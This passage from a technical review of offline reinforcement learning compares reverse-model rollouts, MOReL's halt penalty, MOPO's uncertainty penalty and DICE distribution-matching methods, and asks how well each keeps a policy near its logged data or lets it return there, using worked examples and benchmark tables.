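The imagined path runs 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and ends in the data. In the true system, the action −0.7 never brings the state back from 4, so training on this path would teach the policy an action that fails.

An accurate reverse model would have avoided the mistake, even with the same actions. Its rollout goes back through 1, 1.42 and 1.76 and approaches 3.5 without passing it. Beyond 3.5, that action no longer leads back to the data. Every path is therefore guaranteed to end in the data only within the reverse model, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model's predictions in unfamiliar states.

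A false path can also start at a covered state. Wang and colleagues describe a U-shaped maze whose log contains no collisions, so a forward model may generate a shortcut through a wall. A reverse model trained on the same log also lacks collision data, so it could generate a previous state on the far side of a wall. If the log covers that state, the policy gets a false shortcut where it would otherwise have had good data.

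### What reversing the direction achieves

To test the direction, Wang and colleagues built a version of ROMI that imagines forward. These are average scores for BCQ over three training runs, on Maze2D, where a point must reach a goal and stay there, and on AntMaze:

| Tasks | BCQ alone | With forward paths | With reverse paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (6 datasets) | 40.6 | 32.3 | 105.0 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 20.8 | 35.8 | 42.3 |

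Forward paths made BCQ worse in Maze2D, while reverse paths more than doubled its score. On twelve locomotion datasets, with CQL as the base method, reverse paths averaged 69.2 and forward paths 56.2. Nearly half of that lead came from Hopper's medium log, where the forward version scored 1.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that direction matters most where there are obstacles the log doesn't show. They chose ROMI's η by trying five values in each domain, which may have favored ROMI over the forward version.

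They also measured how far the deployed policy was from the data, which is unusual in this literature. They averaged the distance to the nearest logged state over all the steps of a test episode. In the U-shaped maze, ROMI's policy stayed about as close to the logged states as BCQ's. The policy trained on forward paths strayed farther, as did that of MOPO, a forward-model method that penalizes uncertain predictions. Results were similar in the medium maze. In the large maze, however, ROMI's distance was comparable to that of both forward methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large maze's narrow passages.

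These distances come from policies that started normally, so they measure whether a policy stays near its data but not whether it can return. They also depend on what happens at the goal. In the log, the agent keeps moving, and BCQ's policy oscillated around the goal, while ROMI's policy learned to stay there. Spending many steps near well-covered positions would lower the average distance, regardless of what happened on the way.

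The rollout length limits how far from the data a policy can practice. In Maze2D, ROMI did about as well with 20 steps as with five. In AntMaze, the average score fell from 42.3 with five steps to 27.4 with ten, and in one large maze the score fell from 37.5 with one step to zero with ten. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Wang and colleagues used one step throughout, and a policy doesn't learn much more from a single imagined step than from SDC's perturbations. For HalfCheetah, the reverse model's squared error on held-out transitions was two to eleven times the forward model's, depending on the log.

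ROMI also needs a log with good trajectories to connect to, as its inventors acknowledge. If the log is poor, a path into the data leads the policy to states where it has no good trajectory to follow.

### Checking one model against the other

A forward model can help catch false predecessors. In *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*, Lyu, Li and Lu (2022) train forward and backward models and keep only the imagined transitions on which the two agree. They call this method confidence-aware bidirectional offline model-based imagination (CABI).

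When the reverse model generates a state s̃ before s′, the forward model predicts what follows s̃, and CABI measures the distance between that prediction and s′. For a transition generated forward from s, the reverse model predicts the previous state, and CABI compares it with s. CABI then sorts each batch by this distance and keeps the closest 20%. Keeping a fixed share avoids tuning a threshold for each dataset, but CABI then keeps a fifth of a batch even if every transition in it is wrong.

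In the running example, the false imagined step goes from state 4 to state 2 with action −0.7. A forward model with the true dynamics would predict 4.1, and the difference of 2.1 would probably get the transition removed. But a forward model that ignores the action and halves the state can also fit this log. It would predict exactly 2, so the false step would pass with a perfect score. Lyu and colleagues criticize ensemble variance for this weakness. Their own two models differ more than the members of an ensemble do, but they are also trained on the same log, with the same gaps.

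Lyu and colleagues illustrate the filter with a square map that has a danger zone in the middle. They trained models on 10,000 steps of a random policy. On its own, the reverse model generated many states outside the square and many inside the danger zone. The forward model also generated many in the zone. The filter removed these states. Some of the deleted transitions were probably accurate, since a random agent can step into the zone. The filter's caution is a drawback for recovery, because it tends to remove the unfamiliar states from which a policy would need to practice returning.

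On twelve Adroit datasets, where a simulated hand handles tools and other objects, the average scores were:

| Training data for BCQ | Average score |
|---|---|
| Log only | 39.7 |
| With forward paths | 43.4 |
| With reverse paths | 43.9 |
| With both, unfiltered | 44.1 |
| With both, filtered (CABI) | 50.6 |

Here the direction made almost no difference, and the filter accounted for most of the gain. That fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, since these tasks have no hidden walls. But the two studies are not directly comparable. Lyu and colleagues left ROMI itself out of their tests because its code includes other components, such as prioritized sampling and knowledge of when an episode ends. Also, about half of CABI's gain over BCQ came from a single dataset, expert demonstrations of moving a ball.

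On four of the Adroit datasets, Lyu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which 20% of the imagined data to keep. The average score was 78.9 with CABI's check, 71.3 when they kept the data with the lowest ensemble variance, and 64.7 when they chose at random, slightly below the 66.6 that BCQ scored without imagined data. Bad imagined data can do far more damage than that. With TD3+BC on Hopper's medium dataset, the score was 100.4 when CABI kept 20% of the imagined data, 32.3 when it kept half, and 3.1 when it kept everything.

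To test whether agreement between the forward and reverse models indicates accuracy, CABI's developers measured prediction errors on logged transitions, where the true outcome is known. For one door-opening log, the forward error fell from 24.7 to 0.05 when they counted only transitions that passed the filter. For one hammering log, the reverse error fell only from 1,984 to 1,602. These measurements can't show how well the filter works outside the data. The developers evaluated the policies only by return, so it is unknown whether CABI's policies stay closer to the log.

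### Seeking an anchor without moving to it

*Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2024) uses reverse rollouts to change how a policy represents an unfamiliar state. Its method, COCOA, starts at a logged state, takes a random logged action and works backward for one to three steps. It repeats roughly the same action at each step so that the path heads away from the data. A second, anchor-seeking policy then learns by imitation to take these actions at the imagined states, which should lead it back to the data.

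At deployment, the anchor-seeking policy acts only inside a learned forward model. From the current state s, the model imagines following it for the same number of steps, and the state where it ends up is the anchor s̃. The main policy then receives s in two parts, the anchor and the difference s − s̃, and computes

φ₁(s − s̃) · φ₂(s̃),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are learned networks that output vectors. A small further network turns the result into an action. The critic splits its input in the same way. The hope is that a network which has seen both parts before, though never together, will respond sensibly to the combination.

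Suppose the state in the running example is 2. The anchor-seeking policy might choose −1.4, which gives the anchor 1 and a difference of 1. The main policy receives these two numbers, but the real state is still 2, and the main policy may choose any action, including one that leads farther away. SDC and OSR train the policy to move to a covered state, while COCOA only describes the current state relative to a covered state. Both the anchor and the difference also have to be familiar. If the anchor-seeking policy followed the logged rule at covered states, a single step there would never give a difference above 0.5, so the difference of 1 would be new.

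COCOA raised the average D4RL locomotion score of all four methods to which Song and colleagues added it:

| Base method | Alone | With COCOA | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 61.6 | 64.0 | 10 of 12 |
| IQL | 77.0 | 77.3 | 3 of 9 |
| MOPO | 67.2 | 70.1 | 7 of 12 |
| MOBILE | 70.6 | 74.8 | 9 of 12 |

MOBILE, like MOPO, penalizes uncertainty in a forward model. Song and colleagues searched for new penalty weights and rollout lengths on most datasets when they added COCOA to these two methods, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

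Their ablation varied the choice of anchor, not the direction of the rollouts, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of reverse rollouts. They replaced the anchor-seeking policy with a search over 30 random logged states, preferring those whose difference from the current state resembled differences between states in the log. CQL's average score fell to 48.4, well below its score without COCOA. Thirty candidates is very few for a log of a million states, so the result supports learned anchors only over this small search.

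The experiments measure only return. COCOA's anchor-seeking policy is the part most like a recovery policy, and a robot could execute its actions directly. Song and colleagues did not test whether it would bring a displaced robot back to the states the data covers.

### Generating whole paths with diffusion

ROMI predicts one step at a time, so its errors build up over a long path. In *RTDiff*, Yang and Wang (2025) use a diffusion model to generate reverse trajectories of adjustable length, and report better performance for several offline algorithms. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023) uses ROMI's reverse action generator to produce varied paths backward from goals. It also proposes a version that stitches logged trajectories together and needs no learned reverse model.

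*BiTrajDiff* (2025) generates trajectories both forward and backward from a state, using an independent diffusion process for each direction. Its premise is that earlier generators tend to vary the logged trajectories locally without connecting different patterns of behavior. Joining the two segments could link parts of the log that no logged trajectory connects. The segment leading up to a covered state can serve as an example of recovery, but the segment after it can leave the data like any other forward rollout.

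## Penalizing unknown states with a halt that deployment does not have

Perturbed states and reverse paths give a policy practice outside its data, whereas *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains the policy to stay inside. It fits a dynamics model to the logged data and trains the policy in simulated episodes. If the policy reaches a state-action pair that the model may not predict reliably, the simulation moves it to an artificial halt state, where it receives a low reward forever. The real environment has no halt state, so a deployed policy that leaves its data keeps acting.

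### How MOReL builds its training model

MOReL has four steps:

1. Train four neural networks to predict the next state from a state and an action. They start from different random weights and see the data in different orders.
2. Measure how much the networks disagree about a pair, using the largest distance between any two predictions: disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖. A pair is unknown if this exceeds a threshold, and known otherwise.
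3. Build a pessimistic Markov decision process. A known pair leads to the next state that the learned model predicts. An unknown pair leads to HALT, and HALT leads only to itself. The reward is −κ in HALT and the ordinary r(s, a) everywhere else.
4. Train the policy in this process with any planning or reinforcement learning method. Kidambi and colleagues use a policy-gradient method.

The threshold is μ + βσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement over all logged pairs. Kidambi and colleagues tuned β between 0 and the value that sets the threshold to the largest disagreement among those pairs.

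In their code, the halt ends the simulated episode and gives the policy one large negative reward, instead of lasting forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single reward of −100 has the same effect as a reward of −1 at every step forever.

### What the performance bound covers

The theory uses a stricter detector. A pair counts as known only if the learned next-state distribution is guaranteed to be within α of the true one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Agreement among four networks does not guarantee this. The requirement is also extreme in a deterministic simulator, because the total variation distance between two different points is 1, however close they are.

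Let R be the largest possible size of a reward, and set κ = R. Let T be the number of steps before a policy first takes an unknown pair in the real environment, with T infinite if it never does. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return J in the real environment and its return Jₚ in the pessimistic process satisfy

J − Δ − 2R/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ] ≤ Jₚ ≤ J + Δ,

with Δ = 2R/(1 − γ) · d₀ + 2γR/(1 − γ)² · α.

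Here d₀ is the total variation distance between the true and learned distributions of starting states. Δ covers the learned model's errors on known pairs, which can build up over an episode. The term with T covers the halt. Until step T, a real episode and a pessimistic one can run identically. Afterwards, the pessimistic one earns −R per step and the real one earns at most R, so their returns differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), discounted by γᵀ. The real episode can't do worse than the pessimistic one, because no reward is lower than −R. The proof uses no other fact about what happens after the policy leaves the known region.

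The bound on MOReL's final policy follows from these inequalities. If the planner comes within ε of the best return in the pessimistic process, the final policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most

ε + 2Δ + 2R/(1 − γ) · E[γ^(T*)].

T* is the time at which the optimal policy first takes an unknown pair. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the last term is 181 if T* is 10, 73 if T* is 100, and 1.3 if T* is 500. Returns range from −100 to 100, so a bound of 200 or more would hold for any policy. The model-error part of 2Δ is 39,600α, which alone reaches 200 unless α is below about 0.005.

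The bound does not limit how soon the learned policy leaves its data, because T* is defined for the optimal policy. A high return in the pessimistic process limits this only weakly. A policy that earns 1 per step for 300 steps and is then certain to halt, receiving −1 per step from then on, has a discounted return of 90 out of a possible 100.

With enough data, every state-action pair that the behavior policy takes becomes known. The behavior policy's T is then infinite, so MOReL's policy should do at least about as well as the behavior policy. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a performance guarantee for a variant that also learns the reward function.

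Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case. Their example is a row of states in which one of three actions leads toward a reward at the far end, but the log contains the right action only at the two ends. Any learner has to guess in the states between, and the expected time to cross grows exponentially with the length of the row. So no offline method can guarantee good behavior in unknown states without assuming something about how they resemble the known ones.

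### When leaving the data still pays

A halt penalty makes leaving the data expensive, but a planner will still accept the risk if the reward is high enough. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the halt state pays −1 per step. A covered course pays 1 per step, for a return of 100. A riskier course pays 1.5 per step, but each step has a probability q of leading to the halt state, which is worth −100. The return V of the riskier course satisfies

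V = 1.5 + 0.99 · ((1 − q) · V − 100q),

which gives V = (1.5 − 99q) / (0.01 + 0.99q).

This exceeds 100 whenever q is below 0.5/198, or about 0.0025. At that rate, the policy leaves the known region within 1,000 steps with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. The planner can still select this policy because a discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps away, and the average wait before a halt is about 400 steps.

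A lower halt reward reduces the risk that the planner will accept:

| Halt reward per step | Highest q at which the risk pays | Chance of leaving within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0051 | 99% |
| −1 | 0.0025 | 92% |
| −10 | 0.00046 | 37% |
| −100 | 0.00005 | 5% |

A longer planning horizon also lowers the limit on q. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a halt reward of −1, the limit drops to 0.00025 and the chance of leaving drops to 22%. All of these figures hold only if the model estimates q correctly. If the detector misses some unknown pairs, the simulated policy halts less often than it should, and the planner accepts more real risk than the table shows.

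A halt reward of zero can attract the policy to unknown states. On the navigation map used to test SDC, the agent lost 0.1 per step until it reached the goal. If the goal were far enough away, halting at zero reward would give a higher return than reaching it. Kidambi and colleagues found that the exact halt reward mattered little as long as it wasn't positive, but in their tasks positive rewards indicated progress. They leave open whether the finding holds for other tasks.

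Researchers still use the halt idea. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off simulated episodes in unreliable regions and shows that this is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style process with a halt reward of zero.

### Scores and the threshold experiment

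MOReL's benchmark results were strong for 2020. On an older set of 20 locomotion logs, it had the best average return on 12. On twelve D4RL datasets, it had the highest average normalized score, though Kidambi and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers:

| Dataset | CQL | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 10.8 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| Walker2d, random | 7.0 | 13.6 | 37.3 |
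| Hopper, medium-replay | 48.6 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 46.2 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 54.9 | 36.6 | 64.4 |

The largest single part of MOReL's lead over CQL comes from Hopper's medium-replay log. CQL scores only 48.6 there, and this low score also inflated the leads of C-CQL and OSR.

During training in the learned model without the halt, returns on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d rose at first but often fell after a few hundred updates, as the policy began to exploit the model's errors. MOReL's returns rose almost steadily.

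An experiment on Hopper varied the detector's threshold, with a halt reward of zero. The thresholds below are multiples of the largest disagreement on any logged pair:

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic process | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halt | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The pessimistic return was below the real return at thresholds up to 1, as the theory predicts, and above it with a looser threshold or none. A very tight threshold also hurt performance, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training when so many episodes end abruptly.

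A practitioner with only the log can't see the right-hand column, and choosing the setting with the highest return in the model would mean choosing no halt. Kidambi and colleagues set their hyperparameters by running policies in the real environment, so their scores show what MOReL can achieve with such tuning, not with logged data alone.

### A graded penalty instead of a halt

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the halt with a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. Their method trains the policy on the reward

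r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the pair. The simulated episode then continues. Yu and colleagues point out that this lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, where MOReL would have ended the episode.

Suppose a detour of three uncertain steps leads from a course with a reward of 1 per step to one with a reward of 1.5. If each uncertain step also yields 1 and carries a penalty of 5, the penalties total about 15 and the better course adds about 49, so MOPO's planner takes the detour. In MOReL's process with a halt reward of −1, the first uncertain step reduces the return to −98, so the planner avoids the detour.

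If u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the resulting policy's real return is at least

J(π) − 2λ · (discounted sum of u along π's path in the model)

for every policy π. As with MOReL, the bound concerns return and allows the policy to leave the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical u comes with no guarantee, and NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) records that reviewers mentioned the looseness of the bound.

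MOPO's most distinctive results come from tasks that require leaving the data. Yu and colleagues took a log of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to favor jumping. MOPO's policy averaged 4,017, while the best logged episode scored 1,809. Without the penalty, the average was −981 and varied enormously between training runs. They also trained a simulated ant to run at an angle, using a log of it learning to run straight ahead:

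| Angle | Average logged episode | Best logged episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | −902 | 839 | −503 |

So the penalty lets a policy go somewhat beyond its data, but not far. Unlike a halt, it also gives the policy some practice there. In the D4RL tests, simulated episodes lasted only one or five steps from a logged state. In the angle task, episodes lasted 25 steps and used random actions, which worked better than the policy's own. The model's predictions beyond the data may be wrong, so the policy may learn the wrong response.

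MOPO does worse when the best policy is already in the log. On Hopper's medium-expert log, it scored 23.7, while plain imitation scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also observes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance from logs that contain it.

### After the policy leaves the known region

MOReL trains a policy to avoid unknown states but not to act cautiously in them, so a policy that avoids them well can still act badly once it is in one. In the running example, suppose the detector flags every pair with s beyond 1. The three policies compared earlier agree on the data and differ only beyond it. If they start inside the known region, they never leave it, so they have the same return in the pessimistic process. But if a push moves the state to 2, the policy that outputs zero there lets the state grow.

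Training can also teach the policy to act recklessly at the edge of the known states. A known action may lead to a state in which every action is unknown. Under the formula in step 3, whichever action the policy takes there, it collects one ordinary reward before it halts, so training favors the action with the highest immediate reward regardless of its consequences. (Kidambi and colleagues describe the penalty in their text as arriving at once, which would make all actions there equally bad.) A network might still behave sensibly beyond the edge if it generalizes from states just inside, where it learned to steer inward, but nothing in the training objective ensures this.

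The experiments offer some support for avoidance and none for caution. The pessimistic return stayed close to the real return, as one would expect if the policies rarely reached unknown pairs. But Kidambi and colleagues did not count how often deployed policies left the known region. At the tightest threshold, the real return was 767 points higher than the pessimistic one, perhaps because the robot often left that region and kept collecting reward. To test caution, they would have had to start policies in unknown states. Yu and colleagues warn that a policy may behave unpredictably in situations it has not encountered.

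### Stopping, switching controllers or calling a person

One remedy is to run the detector during deployment and stop the system when the detector raises an alarm, so that the halt is real. This works for a cart that carries boxes across a level warehouse floor. The detector scores a state and an action together, so it can reject an action before the cart takes it. The pessimistic process then matches deployment fairly closely, and the practitioner can set the halt reward to reflect the actual loss from a stop.

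Stopping requires a detector that recognizes unfamiliar pairs in time and rarely raises false alarms. The stop must also work in the unfamiliar state, since brakes that hold on dry concrete may slip on a wet ramp. Finally, stops must be rare enough for the cart to be useful. At ten decisions per second, the riskier course in the earlier example would stop the cart about every 40 seconds.

A small fixed-wing airplane can't stop in midair. Its detector could instead hand control to a fallback controller, such as a simple autopilot that levels the wings and circles. The fallback must be able to handle the state in which it takes over, and it must take over early enough. Suppose that actions in the running example can't exceed 0.7 in size, so no controller can bring the state back from beyond 3.5. A push moves the state to 2, and the action is zero until the fallback takes over. The state grows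 to 2.40, 2.88 and 3.46 over three steps, and a fallback that starts then can still bring it back. After a fourth step, the state is 4.15, which is past the limit. Action filters with guarantees are meant to compute such limits in advance.

The system could also call a person. A stopped cart can wait several minutes for a warehouse worker to reach it. A remote pilot has to act while the airplane is still recoverable, so the airplane probably needs a fallback controller while the pilot works out what is happening. In both cases, the person must be available and know how to act in a state that the log doesn't cover.

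### Adapting during deployment

The policy could instead learn what to do after it leaves the data. Ni and colleagues list several ways in which a deployed policy can adapt:

- Its actions can depend on everything it has observed so far, with no change to its weights.
- It can search over possible futures before acting.
- It can update its weights temporarily, using a little new data.
- It can continue reinforcement learning online, with permanent updates and much more data.

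They favor a Bayesian approach, in which the policy starts with a range of environments that fit the log and narrows the range as it acts:

P(environment | log, new observations) ∝ P(environment | log) · P(new observations | environment, log).

In the running example, one step outside the data is enough to identify the true dynamics, which a million logged steps could not do. The log fits every linear model ps + qa with p − 0.7q = 0.5. Suppose a push moves the state to 2, the policy applies −0.7, and the next state is 1.7. Then 2p − 0.7q = 1.7 as well, and the two equations give p = 1.2 and q = 1. The policy can now use these values to calculate its way back. If the push had moved the state to 4, the same action would also have revealed the dynamics, but actions limited to 0.7 could not have brought the state back.

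Adaptation therefore requires the system to survive its first steps outside the data. The true environment must also be among those the policy considers. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, trained a network on random artificial environments so that it could learn new ones from experience without changing its weights. They note that the network relies on the assumptions built into those environments when data is sparse, and that when these assumptions mislead is an open question. They tested it only on small grid problems. In one with slippery moves and holes, the network needed a median of 27 episodes to converge. Failing 27 times would be acceptable for a cart that stopped safely each time, but not for an airplane that could crash.

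A halt during training works against adaptation because it ends the simulated episode just as the policy reaches unfamiliar states, where it would receive new information to learn from. Similarly, Ni and colleagues object to strong conservatism because actions that training has made very unlikely are hard to rediscover later, even if they would have helped.

They also consider the case for conservatism, which is that pessimism protects offline training from overestimated values and suits high-stakes uses. They answer that an adaptive policy can still be moderately conservative and risk-averse. However, they concede that overestimation returns when conservatism is relaxed, and they have only early evidence that long simulated episodes reduce it. Their position paper has no experiments. It proposes that benchmarks measure returns over several episodes in the same environment to show how quickly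 a policy improves, although for the airplane the first episode would matter most.

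## Constraining where a policy spends its time

MOReL's halt penalizes a policy when it reaches an unknown state-action pair. Another way to discourage drift is to penalize the difference between the share of time the policy spends in each state and that state's share of the log. DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods do this without needing a dynamics model or a familiarity threshold.

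### The discounted state-action distribution

A policy's state visitation distribution is the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. Including the action gives the discounted state-action distribution:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected return is the average reward under d, divided by 1 − γ, so one can search for a good d instead of a good policy.

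Some distributions are impossible, since a robot can't spend half its time in a room that it never enters. A distribution d belongs to some policy only if it satisfies a flow equation at every state:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · Σ T(s | s̄, ā) · d(s̄, ā), where the last sum is over all pairs (s̄, ā).

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and T(s | s̄, ā) is the probability of moving to s from s̄ after action ā. The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting in s or arriving from another state-action pair.

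DICE methods look for the d that maximizes

E[r(s, a)] − α · D(d ‖ d_D), with (s, a) drawn from d.

d_D is the log's distribution over state-action pairs. The divergence D is the average of f(d/d_D) over the log, where f is a convex function. With f(x) = ½(x − 1)², D is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the policy's distribution d matches d_D and infinite if the policy spends any time where the log has no data.

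### How small deviations add up

Suppose a policy copies the behavior policy, except that at each step it has a 1% chance of taking an action that leaves the data. A constraint that compares the two policies' actions one logged state at a time measures a difference of only 1%. Yet after 100 steps, 63% of the runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) have left the data.

The harm from leaving the data depends on how soon the policy returns, if it does. With γ = 0.99, a policy that never returns spends about 50% of its discounted time outside the data, while one with an even chance of returning at each step outside spends only 2%. The action constraint penalizes both policies equally because they behave identically at logged states. Total variation distance between the visitation distributions would distinguish them, since it is at least 0.50 for the first policy and about 0.02 for the second. The chi-squared divergence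 would rule out both.

As with MOReL's halt, discounting weakens a finite penalty late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a policy that drifts away from the data in the second half of a 1,000-step episode incurs almost no discounted penalty.

### From AlgaeDICE to OptiDICE

Measuring d for a new policy requires running it, so DICE methods instead estimate the density ratio w(s, a) = d(s, a)/d_D(s, a) from logged transitions. *DualDICE* (2019) showed how to obtain these ratios by training a function on these transitions, and used them to evaluate a given policy.

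In *AlgaeDICE*, Nachum, Dai and colleagues (2019) used the same approach to improve a policy under the objective above. They added the divergence to make the derivation work, not as a strong constraint. Their method trains a function of state and action against the policy, and the function's targets include the policy's action at the next state. This action may be missing from the log, which brings back the overestimation problem of ordinary critics.

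Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, avoid such actions by optimizing over d itself. They attach a Lagrange multiplier ν(s) to the flow equation at each state. Rearranging the terms then gives

L(w, ν) = (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀)] + E[w(s, a) · e(s, a) − α · f(w(s, a))],

with e(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

The first average is over starting states and the second over logged pairs. The multiplier ν acts as a value function, and e as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than ν predicts for that state. Computing e requires the next state but no next action.

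OptiDICE maximizes L over w and minimizes it over ν. For a fixed ν, the best ratio has a formula. With the chi-squared divergence it is

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/α).

A state-action pair with zero advantage keeps its share of the log, a pair with a positive advantage gets a larger share, and a pair with an advantage of −α or less gets none. Substituting this formula leaves a single convex minimization over ν, which is easier to solve than AlgaeDICE's nested problem. In practice, OptiDICE replaces the average over next states with the one next state recorded in the log. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment but biases the objective upward when transitions are random.

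### Turning ratios into a policy

When a table can hold every state-action pair, π(a | s) is proportional to w(s, a) · d_D(s, a), so the policy never takes an unlogged action. For continuous actions, the obvious substitute is weighted behavior cloning, which imitates each logged action with weight w. Lee and colleagues found that this works poorly because it trains the policy only where the optimal policy's distribution overlaps with the log. If w is zero for every action at a logged state, the policy learns nothing there. A small disturbance that moves the policy into such a state could cause as much trouble as one that moves it outside the data.

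OptiDICE therefore trains the policy at all logged states, by maximizing

E[log w(s, a)] − KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_D(· | s)), with s from the log and a from π.

π_D is a clone of the behavior policy. The formula for w requires a logged reward and next state, so a network has to estimate w for the policy's own actions, some of which are new. This last step also constrains actions one state at a time, so a trained network can still accumulate small deviations, although the exact solution would never leave the data.

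OptiDICE had the highest score on 7 of 15 D4RL datasets. In Maze2D it scored 111.0, 145.2 and 155.7, while the best of eight earlier methods scored 88.2, 33.8 and 40.6. It was much less reliable on locomotion. On the medium datasets, it scored 94.1 on Hopper, where the best earlier method scored 58.0, but only 21.8 on Walker2d, where the best scored 81.1. OptiDICE remained stable with γ = 1, which leaves late drift undiscounted, whereas CQL became unstable as γ approached 1.

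Later methods, including *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still use weighted cloning. *AlberDICE* (2023) describes a further problem when several agents act together. Suppose two robots carry a table around a pillar, and both go left in half the logged runs and both go right in the other half. If each robot clones its own half of the data, they choose different sides half the time, a joint action that the log doesn't contain.

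### Gradients that cancel

OptiDICE often scores lower than methods that constrain only actions, although it starts from a stricter objective. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODICE*, trace this to the training of ν, which they write as V. (Liyuan Mao leads this group, while Yixiu Mao led the work on SCAS.) For each logged transition from s to s′, the gradient of the main loss term is proportional to

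γ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s).

The forward gradient, the term with ∇V(s), helps the policy identify the best logged actions. The backward gradient is the term with ∇V(s′). Consecutive states are usually similar, so the two gradients can largely cancel. Suppose V has two weights, with ∇V(s) = (1, 0) and ∇V(s′) = (0.95, 0.3). With γ = 0.99, γ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s) is about (−0.06, 0.30), so the backward gradient cancels 94% of the forward gradient.

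Dropping the backward gradient avoids the conflict but also removes the constraint on states. Mao, Xu and colleagues show that the result is essentially EQL, an offline method that constrains only actions. Their method, O-DICE, keeps the part of the backward gradient that is perpendicular to the forward gradient. In the example, this part is (0, 0.3), and the sum becomes (−1, 0.3).

They argue that the perpendicular part restores a constraint on states, but their theorems are about the value function. Under certain conditions, the update makes V's gradients at consecutive states less alike. In a linear model, when these gradients are too alike, a little noise can reverse which of the two states has the higher value. This is a reason to expect more reliable values near the data, but it doesn't limit how much time the policy spends elsewhere.

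Adding up their D4RL scores gives these totals, where S-DICE is their version without the backward gradient:

| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| OptiDICE | 444.9 | 104.6 |
| S-DICE | 641.2 | 341.1 |
| EQL | 730.5 | 393.8 |
| O-DICE | 760.7 | 452.2 |

OptiDICE's own paper reports a total score of 529.3 on the same locomotion datasets, which is still far behind. The gap between S-DICE and O-DICE suggests that the perpendicular part helps. However, S-DICE should behave much like EQL but scores 89 points less on locomotion, so implementation details matter too. O-DICE leads EQL there by only 30 points.

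Two other tests bear on robustness. In the first, O-DICE's worst episode out of ten was closer to its average than the worst episodes of EQL and S-DICE were to theirs. In the second, the methods imitated an expert from a single trajectory of 1,000 steps, and O-DICE averaged 68 over eight trajectories while plain cloning averaged 51. The second test is more informative because a policy trained on so little data probably strays from it often. However, neither test displaced the agent or measured its distance from the logged data.

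*Average-DICE* (2025) estimates the density ratio for states by regression and leaves its use in training policies to future work.

### New actions that lead to logged states

DICE methods constrain state-action pairs, so they penalize an unlogged action even if it leads to a covered state. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2024) constrains only the states. In the running example, the logged action at state 0.5 is −0.35, which leads to 0.25. The unlogged action 0.2 leads to 0.8, which the log also covers, so the framework allows it. It forbids the action 1.4 because that leads to 2, which the log doesn't cover.

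Their critic assigns values to moves between states:

Q(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, s″),

with the maximum over logged states s″ that a single action can reach from s′. An inverse dynamics model then supplies the action. For deterministic environments, Hepburn and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is never worse than one restricted to logged pairs. To find the optimal policy, the log has to contain every state, but no longer every action in every state.

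A 10-by-10 maze with only four logged trajectories illustrates the difference. The state-constrained policy reached the goal from all 57 logged positions, while the policy restricted to logged state-action pairs reached it from 11. The learner had the information that neighboring cells were reachable.

For robots, StaCQ has to learn which states are reachable. An inverse model proposes an action that should lead from state s to a candidate state, and a forward model predicts the resulting state. StaCQ accepts the candidate if the predicted state is close enough to it in every coordinate.

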